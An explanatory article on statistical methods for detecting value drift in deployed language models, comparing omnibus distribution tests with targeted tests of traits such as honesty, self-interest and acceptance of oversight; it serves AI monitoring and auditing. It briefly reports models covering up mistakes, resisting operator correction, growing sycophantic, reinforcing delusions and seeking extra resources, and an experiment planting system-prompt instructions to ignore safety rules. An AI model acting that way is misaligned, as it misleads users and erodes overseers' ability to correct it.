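# Omnibus Distribution Tests and Targeted Construct Tests for AI Value Drift

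## What is being compared when a model is tested for value drift?

Value drift in a language model is a change over time in the priorities and dispositions its behaviour shows. A chatbot that used to admit its mistakes may begin to cover them up, or one that used to accept correction from its operator may begin to resist it. Companies keep altering their models after release, so anyone who relies on a model, or once certified it as safe, has reason to check whether it still behaves as it did. Two kinds of statistical test can help with this. An omnibus test checks for any difference between the old model's replies and the new model's. A targeted test checks for a change in scores on traits chosen in advance, such as honesty or acceptance of human oversight. Researchers call such a trait, measured through observable replies, a construct.

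Omnibus distribution tests and targeted construct tests evaluate different hypotheses, so a report that a model "has drifted" can mean different things depending on which kind of test was used.

### How a released model changes

The most direct way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. This alters its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. Providers fine-tune their own models, and businesses fine-tune them again for uses such as customer service or medical triage. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that changing parameters for one task can alter behaviour on any other.

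What users experience can change even when the model's parameters do not. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface. The system includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the safety filters and the routing of questions. The surface includes differences between a chat website and the API, the interface through which other software queries the model. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. A model's name is a poor guide to whether anything has changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

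How often an endpoint (one model at one provider's address) appears to change varies widely by provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints with hourly queries for more than four months. It reports 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider with the highest rate, and none at OpenAI's nineteen endpoints.

Memory can also cause drift. Some AI agents store lessons from past tasks and retrieve them for new ones, so their behaviour changes while the underlying model stays fixed, as *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that memory systems raised sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy, by up to 40% over a baseline without stored memory. A tester who sends every prompt to a fresh session will miss this drift.

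Some of the changes are large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two rounds of long conversations between ChatGPT-5 and a simulated user who brought up conspiracies and delusions. The rounds were two months apart and used the same API name. In August 2025, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 3 October 2025 that trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. This update may explain part of the reversal, but the note concerns the ChatGPT product, and the tests used the API.

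In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested a model that picked startups to invest in. A year later, the model served under the same identifier still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference was only about four fifths as large. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it serves a model, from product drift, where the provider replaces or retires the model behind the name. Comparing behaviour can detect either kind of drift, but cannot by itself show which one occurred.

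### Why a value has to be inferred

Testing a model for value drift requires posing many questions, collecting many replies and looking for a pattern. One revealing reply doesn't settle much, since the next may go the other way. Asking the model whether its values have changed doesn't work either because, as Kaplan notes, the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself.

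In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a value as a hidden position expressed through stances. They asked a model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", drew five replies to each, and had GPT-4o classify every reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define the model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance across all replies to that topic's questions, and drift as the difference between two such averages. Training a small Llama model on real chat conversations raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, while training the same model on a synthetic set of instructions changed it by 0.01.

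It is debatable whether these averages are values. A model that stays neutral on immigration might have no leaning, or it might have learned to withhold one, and the replies would look alike. Neither the behavioural definition nor the tests based on it distinguish between these two cases.

### The output distribution and the two null hypotheses

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. Every possible reply y to a prompt x therefore has some probability P(y|x). If each prompt in a fixed set has a weight π(x), its share of the questions, then the products π(x)P(y|x) form the model's output distribution on those prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two models in this way. Below, P stands for the whole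 distribution of the old model and Q for that of the new one.

Such a distribution is too large to write out. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so with 25 prompts and 50-token replies, the number of possible prompt-and-reply pairs has more than 250 digits. Testers have only samples from P and Q, so they need a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding from two sets of samples whether both come from the same distribution.

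Every such test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim of no change that the data may or may not overturn. For an omnibus test it is

P = Q.

A targeted test needs a score s(x, y) for each reply, for example 1 if the reply accepts human oversight and 0 if it does not. The score usually comes from another model that acts as a judge. The average score under the old model is E_P[s], the sum of π(x)P(y|x)s(x, y) over all prompts and replies, and the null hypothesis is

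E_P[s] = E_Q[s].

If P = Q, the two sums have identical terms, so the averages must be equal. A true shift in any average score on the same prompts therefore means that P and Q differ. But P and Q can also differ while the average score stays the same, because an average leaves out nearly everything about the replies. Gao and colleagues found an example in tests of coding ability, where two versions of a Llama model both failed almost every task, one with plausible but incorrect code and the other with gibberish. The two versions had about the same accuracy but very different output distributions.

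The link between the hypotheses is in fact tighter than that. P equals Q exactly when the averages agree for every possible score, since one could choose a score that is 1 for a single reply and 0 for all the rest. The omnibus null therefore bundles together every targeted null anyone could write down, including those for honesty, comma placement and the number of exclamation marks. (A directional test narrows things in the other direction: it is a targeted test for movement one stated way, say towards less honesty.)

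Neither hypothesis is about the model's parameters. A new system prompt can change the replies without changing the parameters, and a small change in the parameters can leave the replies to a given set of prompts unchanged. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), however, does define its null hypothesis in terms of the parameters θ, as θ₀ = θ₁.

### Three kinds of change

In an invented example, a test has one prompt and only four possible replies. In the prompt, an operator tells the model to stop halfway through a task. The tester has named one value, acceptance of oversight, and scores any reply in which the model stops as 1.

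| Reply | Old model | Change in wording only | Change in the named value | Change in an unnamed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I stop." | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| "Of course! Stopping right away." | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| "I stop, and I warn the people who need this work." | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| "I finish the task first." | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

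All three new models differ from the old one in distribution, so with enough replies a suitable omnibus test should flag each of them, but its result would not distinguish one kind of change from another. The average score changes only for the model that has become less willing to stop. It correctly stays at 0.90 for the chattier model, but it also stays there for the model that no longer warns anybody, because the tester did not think to score concern for third parties.

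Deployed models provide examples of each kind of change. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". This appears to be a benign change, because the outputs differ but the values of interest stay the same. The October 2025 update on users in distress changed something that a test of a construct such as care for users should detect. An unnamed change is harder to illustrate, since describing it gives it a name, but a set of questions about honesty and oversight would have missed the shrinking premium for elite universities.

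Unnamed changes can also spread for some time before anyone looks for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but no failing evaluation revealed the change. OpenAI discovered it because users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them.

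Omnibus tests are meant to detect all three kinds of change without distinguishing between them, while targeted tests are meant to detect only a change in a named value.

### Noise, false alarms and missed changes

Two samples from one unchanged model will differ. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7 (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is), the share of unique replies was as high as 1.0, meaning that no two were the same. If a tester in the invented case above gives the old model the prompt 100 times on Monday and 100 times on Tuesday, a gap of four percentage points between the two days' stopping rates would be ordinary, even though the model stops with probability 0.9 on both days.

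A null comparison measures this noise by comparing two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, asking each one 180 questions about self-interest twice. The score typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples, though the average signed difference across all 40 configurations was only 0.6 points. The 95% interval around the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40, as expected by chance. Kaplan also found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a null comparison on one instance can understate the noise in a comparison across two.

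The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the model is unchanged. One way to calculate it for an omnibus test is to pool the old and new replies, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and measure the difference between the groups each time. If 30 of 1,000 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.03.

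A tester who raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, which means the test reports a change in one of twenty comparisons where its null hypothesis is true. If the test ran hourly on one unchanged endpoint, it would produce about 438 false alarms a year. An alarm is false in this sense only when the null hypothesis is true. If an omnibus test reacts to new formatting, it has correctly rejected P = Q, even if the tester doesn't care about formatting.

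Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size and kind. For a targeted test at the 5% level, Kaplan's rule of thumb is that a change must be 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of the noise in the measured difference) to have an 80% chance of being detected. With 100 replies per model in the example above, the standard error is about 4 points, so the test reliably detects only shifts of about 12 points or more. Detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many replies. Changes in rare behaviour take even more. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

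An omnibus test has no single scale for the size of a change, and its power depends on what changed. Gao and colleagues used a test based on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples, with about ten replies per prompt, and measured a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations. The same test did much worse at detecting a slight reduction in numerical precision. A null result from an omnibus or targeted test therefore means only that any change was too small, or of the wrong kind, for that test to detect reliably.

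### Dependence on the prompts

P and Q are distributions over replies to a particular set of prompts, so P = Q can hold even when a model has changed a great deal on other prompts. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints, the company Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed as identical to the original on prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, but failed on coding problems and general instructions. Training on one kind of task often changes replies to other prompts too. When the same researchers fine-tuned a model on code alone, they could detect the difference in its Wikipedia continuations. But this isn't guaranteed, and a targeted test has the same limitation because it averages over the same prompts.

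The conditions under which a model is questioned matter as much as the questions. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their self-interest scores were indistinguishable. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the copy. A tester who sampled only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this difference.

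## How do tests for any change in output work?

An omnibus test reduces a sample of replies from the old model and another from the new one to a single number that tends to be small when P = Q and large when P and Q differ. In principle, the test could compare the two samples' averages on every possible score, but this fails with a few hundred replies because some score will separate almost any two samples of free text, even two from the same model. For example, a score could assign 1 to every reply that appears in the old sample and 0 to everything else.

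Every practical test therefore limits the scores it considers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) fixes a family of scores before anyone looks at the data. A classifier two-sample test learns one score from part of the data and tests it on the rest.

### From features to a distance

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD as the largest gap in average score that any function f in a family F can produce:

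MMD = max over f in F of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]).

The family of functions must be rich enough that the gap is zero only when P = Q, but restricted enough that a moderate sample gives a good estimate of the gap. A kernel provides such a family.

A feature map φ turns each reply y into a list of numbers. The kernel k(y, y′) measures how similar two replies are by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose every reply has two words and the kernel is the share of positions at which the words match. Then k("I agree", "I disagree") = 1/2. Each feature corresponds to a statement such as "the first word is *I*" or "the second word is *agree*", and equals 1/√2 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Each matching position therefore contributes 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2.

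The mean embedding, μ_P = E_P[φ(y)], is the average of the feature lists over all the replies a model might give. It represents the whole distribution of replies, unlike the embeddings discussed below, which each represent a single text. In the two-word case, it shows how often each word appears at each position.

The family F consists of all weighted sums of the features, f(y) = w·φ(y), where the list of weights w has length at most 1. For any such f the gap in averages is w·(μ_P − μ_Q). The gap is largest when w points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and it then equals the length of that difference. So

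MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖,

the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring it and multiplying out gives a formula that contains only the kernel:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are independent replies from the old model and z and z′ are independent replies from the new one. In words, it is the average similarity of two old replies, plus the average similarity of two new replies, minus twice the average similarity of an old reply and a new one. Nobody has to write out the features, which is useful because some kernels have infinitely many.

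With m old replies and n new ones, the standard estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(yᵢ, zⱼ).

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a reply with itself. A reply always matches itself perfectly, so including those terms would push the estimate up. Without them the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true MMD² on average. It can also be negative, even though MMD² is a squared distance.

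### A test with four replies

Suppose the old model replied "I agree" and "I disagree", and the new model replied "You agree" twice. The two old replies match at one of two positions, so their similarity is 0.5. The two new replies are identical, so their similarity is 1. "I agree" has similarity 0.5 with each new reply and "I disagree" has similarity 0 with each, so the average over the four old–new pairs is 0.25. The estimate is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.0.

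To judge whether 1.0 is large, the test compares it with the values the same four replies would give if the labels "old" and "new" were assigned at random. Four replies can be split into two pairs in three ways.

| One pair | Other pair | Similarity within each pair | Average similarity between pairs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I agree, I disagree | You agree, You agree | 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
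| I agree, You agree (first) | I disagree, You agree (second) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| I agree, You agree (second) | I disagree, You agree (first) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The real split gives the largest estimate of the three, so the permutation p-value is 1/3. This is the smallest possible value, because one of the three splits is always the real one, so a test with two replies per model can never detect a change at the 5% level. Three replies per model give ten splits and a smallest p-value of 0.1. Four give 35 splits and a smallest p-value of about 0.03. In practice, tests use hundreds of replies and a random sample of the possible splits.

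Shuffling is one of two ways to find the distribution of the estimate under the null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues mostly used the other, which is to repeatedly draw two fresh samples from the old model and compute the estimate each time. This requires plentiful access to the old model. If the provider has retired it and only stored replies remain, shuffling is the only option. The two methods had similar power in their checks.

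### The witness function and the choice of kernel

The scoring function that produces the largest gap is called the witness function. Up to a constant factor, its value for any text t is

f*(t) = E_P[k(y, t)] − E_Q[k(z, t)],

the average similarity of t to the old replies minus its average similarity to the new ones. For the four replies above it is 0.75 for "I disagree", 0.25 for "I agree" and −0.75 for "You agree". It even gives a value, −0.25, to "You disagree", which neither model wrote. Gretton and colleagues illustrate it with two bell-shaped distributions, a Gaussian and a Laplace, that have the same mean and the same variance. A comparison of averages would find nothing, but the witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution puts more probability, and positive in between. The same function can help with diagnosis after an alarm.

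A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel, in which similarity fades smoothly with distance, is characteristic on vectors of numbers, but the share of matching positions is not a characteristic kernel. For example, an old model might output "I agree" half the time and "You disagree" the other half, while a new model outputs "I disagree" and "You agree" equally often. The two models never give the same reply, but each word appears in its position half the time under both, so the mean embeddings are identical and the MMD is zero.

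The kernel at the far end of the range has a single feature, k(y, y′) = s(y)s(y′), where s is a score such as 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a dishonest one. The squared MMD is then (E_P[s] − E_Q[s])², which makes the test a targeted test. Gao and colleagues make this point with a feature that records whether a piece of code passes an automatic check. An omnibus test and a targeted test can therefore differ only in the kernel.

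A characteristic kernel is not always the best choice. The simplest one for text is the exact-match kernel, which is 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. It is nearly useless for long replies, because a sample of ordinary size may contain no two identical replies, and then every similarity is zero. It works well when there are few possible replies. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare how often two AI services choose each of a fixed set of tools. In that case, the squared MMD is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of frequencies.

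A tester can also make free text behave this way by asking questions with few possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because each model picks some answers much more often than others, and these answers differ between models. They test each question separately and combine the p-values. With five questions and 250 requests, the method had high detection rates across 240 swaps among 16 models. This cost between a third of a cent and five cents. The method could also flag a difference when someone had changed only the model's configuration.

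### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues looked for a kernel that would work on longer replies with small samples. They chose the Hamming kernel, which counts the token positions at which two replies match, so it is the two-word kernel above without the division by length. Like that kernel, it is not characteristic, because it captures how often each token appears at each position but not which tokens appear together. They also set the similarity to zero for replies to different prompts, so the test compares only replies to the same prompt.

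The main experiment used 25 prompts. Each was a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. The reference was the original model at full numerical precision. The altered versions were either quantized, with their parameters stored in fewer bits to save memory, or watermarked, with their word choices nudged to make the text recognisable later. The researchers repeated everything with ten sets of prompts and five models. The median power of 77.4% mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, with 250 replies from each model and a false alarm rate of 5%.

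The table shows that power varies widely around the median at the same sample size. Its last column gives the rejection rate in null comparisons.

| Model | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization | Watermark | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

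8-bit quantization was easy to detect in one Llama model and nearly undetectable in its successor. Still, the Hamming kernel performed much better than the characteristic alternatives. On one set of comparisons with Wikipedia prompts in all five languages, it detected 4-bit quantization with a power of 0.93, while the exact-match kernel had a power of 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. Another characteristic kernel, which counts every substring two replies share, did better than exact matching but needed more replies than the Hamming kernel and was very slow to compute.

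The test also detected fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with a small learning rate on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data, which took only 42 parameter updates, the test's power exceeded 50% for both kinds of training. Training on Wikipedia text was easier to detect and showed up sooner. Replacing the model altogether was the easiest change to detect. Among 13 models, the test had 100% power for nearly every swap, and power dropped to about 75% only for some swaps within the Llama family.

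These swap tests had to compare characters instead of tokens because different models split text into tokens differently. Commercial services also often return plain text, which makes comparing tokens harder. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters reduced the test's power to detect 8-bit quantization from 0.79 to 0.30, and raising it to 0.96 required 50 replies per prompt.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models. Because a provider might reasonably run a model at half precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and half-precision versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four at Amazon Bedrock and all four at Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Because MMD is a distance, it also measured how large the differences were. Perplexity's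 version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The second approach tests whether a classifier can learn to tell old replies from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester labels every old reply 0 and every new reply 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. The classifier trains on the first set and then predicts the labels in the second. Its accuracy on the held-out replies is the test statistic, which the tester converts into a p-value.

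If P = Q, the labels carry no information about the replies, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right. The number of correct guesses among n held-out replies then follows a binomial distribution, so the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 400 held-out replies that is 2.5 percentage points, and the test rejects at the 5% level when accuracy exceeds about 54%. This threshold doesn't apply if one model supplied more of the replies, since a classifier could then beat 50% by always naming that model. The tester can instead shuffle the held-out labels many times and measure the accuracy the classifier reaches by chance. Both models also have to answer the same prompts in the same proportions, or the classifier may learn to recognise the prompts instead of differences between the models' replies.

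The held-out set is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise its training replies and label them perfectly even when nothing has changed. But splitting has a price. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power of the test as

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, ε is the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. Suppose a tester has 400 replies from each model, trains on half of the 800 and ends up with a classifier that is right 55% of the time. With 400 held-out replies, the power is about 64%. If all 800 could have served for testing, it would have been about 88%. Training on fewer replies leaves more for the test but usually produces a worse classifier, and complex classifiers need the most training data. An MMD test with a kernel fixed in advance has no such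 cost, since every reply counts towards the estimate.

In exchange, the classifier learns which features matter. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, which compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial, while an MMD test detected it in 91% of them. The classifier's accuracy is also easy to interpret. An accuracy of 51% means the two models are nearly indistinguishable, even if a huge sample makes the p-value tiny.

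A kernel can be learned in the same way. Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, train neural networks to produce the features that best separate two distributions. They were studying the effects of interventions on images, text and graphs, but they also split the data, learning the kernel on one part, choosing among candidates on another and running the test on a third.

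### Comparing strings or comparing embeddings

Both kinds of test need a way to represent the replies. The Hamming kernel works on the text itself. The alternative is to use a trained model to turn each reply into a vector, called an embedding, and compare the vectors. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) does this with replies from a small Gemma model. It uses the energy test, which is related to MMD but averages distances between replies instead of similarities.

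Embedding kernels are attractive for detecting value drift because they can compare replies by meaning. "You're right" and "That is correct" have no word in common at any position, so a Hamming kernel treats them as entirely different, while a good embedding places them close together. A string kernel can also be badly misled by trivial formatting differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that a Hamming test rejected a provider's version of a Mistral model every time. The provider's software was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

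Embeddings lose information, however. If two different texts receive the same vector, no kernel on the vectors can tell them apart, so even a characteristic kernel on embeddings need not be characteristic on text. Leman and colleagues guard against this by mixing their learned kernel with a characteristic kernel on the raw data and never letting the weight of the second fall to zero. (Embeddings also pick up style, so they are no cure for alarms about formatting.)

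In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the replies of original models from those of their quantized versions. The classifiers were built on four text-encoding models, and each was trained on 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7% for every model and encoder, which is chance level. In earlier work, the same set-up had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%.

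One of the failures was an 8-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same kind of change that the Hamming test detected every time with 250 replies per model. The two experiments used different prompts and temperatures, so they aren't a clean comparison of strings and embeddings. The Hamming test probably did better partly because it compares many replies to the same prompt, while the classifier had to find a signature that holds across thousands of different prompts. The Hamming test doesn't reliably detect quantization either. When Cai and colleagues ran it on smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2.

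### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Newer methods get more out of each query, usually by requiring more access to the model or more control over how it replies.

In Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test, the tester sends each prompt to the audited model only once and draws 100 replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the original model. To score a reply, the tester finds each token's rank in the original model's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those ranks. The tester then records the audited reply's score as a percentile among the 100 reference scores, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, the audited reply is equally likely to land anywhere, so the percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test.

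The researchers used 100 real user prompts and supposed that a dishonest provider might swap the model for only some requests. They averaged the test's power over every possible share of swapped replies, from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average was 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for the Hamming test with the same number of requests. Neither test detected 8-bit versions well, with no average above 0.16. Because the researchers' test reduces each reply to one score, it can miss a change that doesn't alter the distribution of scores. It also requires a local copy of the original model that provides token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT and Claude.

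The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* needs even less text. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests because the computation depends on the hardware and on what other users are asking at the time. The tester therefore sends the request several times in each period, averages each token's log probability and calculates the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

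To measure sensitivity, the paper introduces a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting parameters or adding random noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. Across five models, log-probability tracking had an area under the ROC curve of 0.915, which means an altered model would get a higher test statistic than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The Hamming test scored 0.670, and guessing would score 0.5. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with the Hamming test.

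The drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Alarms are also difficult to confirm. Over months of monitoring, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They asked four providers, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gets close to this sensitivity from text alone, with a method called B3IT. The method uses what the paper calls border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. The model picks the first of these tokens over the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(z₁−z₂)/T)), where z₁ and z₂ are its raw scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature. With a perfect tie, this probability is 0.5 at any temperature. If a tiny update then raises z₁ by 0.01, the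 probability at a temperature of 1 moves to 0.5025, and noticing the change would take a vast number of replies. At a temperature of 0.001, it jumps to 0.99995, and a handful of replies is enough. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise grows without limit for almost every small change if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if one token is ahead.

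Rounding and hardware noise make exact ties common enough to use, though they should otherwise almost never happen. To find them, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then sends each of these prompts 50 more times to establish a baseline. After that, a check needs only three replies to each of five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The Hamming test, even when run at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost.

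The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. B3IT doesn't need log probabilities, but the service must accept a temperature at or near zero and show the first token the model produces. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

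### The changes these experiments looked for

None of these studies was designed to detect a change in values. Gao, Cai, Miao and their colleagues were mainly concerned with providers that compress a model or substitute another one. The fine-tuning in TinyChange used ordinary conversations with GPT-4, chosen because training on them would be realistic and hard to detect. The 77% power against quantization and watermarking therefore does not estimate the chance of detecting that a model has become less honest. Similarly, a shift in the first token after "x" is good evidence that the model or its software has changed, but it is not evidence about honesty.

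Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in the system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and their test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90. They also fine-tuned each of two models on 500 examples from a harmful question-and-answer dataset and, separately, on 500 harmless instructions. The test detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass through the data.

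## How do tests of named values work?

To run a targeted test, the tester defines a trait, writes questions that should reveal it, collects replies from the old and new models, has a judge score the replies, and compares the scores question by question. Kaplan built a test that follows these steps, measured its errors, and tried it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### From a trait to a set of questions

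Kaplan's self-interest construct is whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task requires, or to keep itself running longer than the task requires. The definition also needs a rule for scoring borderline replies. A reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. For acceptance of oversight, a model that agrees to be stopped only on certain conditions scores the same as one that refuses. A more lenient rule would give the same replies a higher score.

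Each basic question, which Kaplan calls a stem, had to have an aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the right answer depended on who was in charge, the setting had to establish who that was, since a user's claim of authority is not proof. A stem also could not ask a chatbot to do something it was unable to do, such as send an email. Another model then wrote six paraphrases of each stem. Thirty stems gave 180 questions, or probes, on self-interest, and another thirty gave 180 on acceptance of oversight. A third battery had 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, each in a single wording, where the aligned reply is a refusal.

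Paraphrasing keeps the result from depending on one wording. Repeated sampling keeps it from depending on one chance reply, and is needed even at a low temperature. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on an emoji-prediction task at a temperature of 0.2, and more than half of the questions received inconsistent answers. Predicting emojis doesn't test values, but it does require judgement, and the same models were highly consistent on mathematics.

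Questions grouped under one name may also not measure one thing. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes from 0 to 4. The scenes came from a psychological survey that sorts moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In people, care and fairness tend to go together. Across the models, care correlated strongly with sanctity and authority but not with fairness. Kirgis suspects this is because every provider trains its models to avoid toxic output of any kind. If so, a change in a model's "care" score might have little to do with care in particular.

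### Scoring the replies

Kaplan used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge to sort each reply into one of the answer categories. To check the judge, Kaplan labelled 20 replies by hand, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more. The judge's labels matched these 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. This check was small and mostly compared one AI with another. But the judge was consistent, giving the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice.

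The judge did worse with replies that misunderstood the question, for example by answering as if it were about the user's situation, and still assigned them a category. Excluding them removed between 24% and 30% of Llama's paired replies, but Kaplan's main findings still held.

A judge's errors partly cancel when the same judge scores both models. Suppose it flags a truly misaligned reply with probability a, and wrongly flags an aligned one with probability b. If the true share of misaligned replies is p, the measured share is

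b + (a − b)p,

so the measured difference between the two models is

(a − b)(p_new − p_old).

False flags add a constant that cancels in the difference, but missed cases make the difference smaller. Kaplan used a separate classifier for medical advice that caught 77% of known harmful answers (a = 0.77) and flagged none of the correct ones (b = 0). With that classifier, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7. If nothing has changed, the expected difference is zero no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

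Kaplan concludes that a judge does not have to be more capable than the model it scores. This conclusion depends on a and b being the same for both models. An update that makes replies longer or vaguer could change how often the judge errs, and the measured difference would then include a change in the judge's accuracy. A null comparison cannot reveal this problem, because both samples come from the same model and share a style.

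### Comparing question by question

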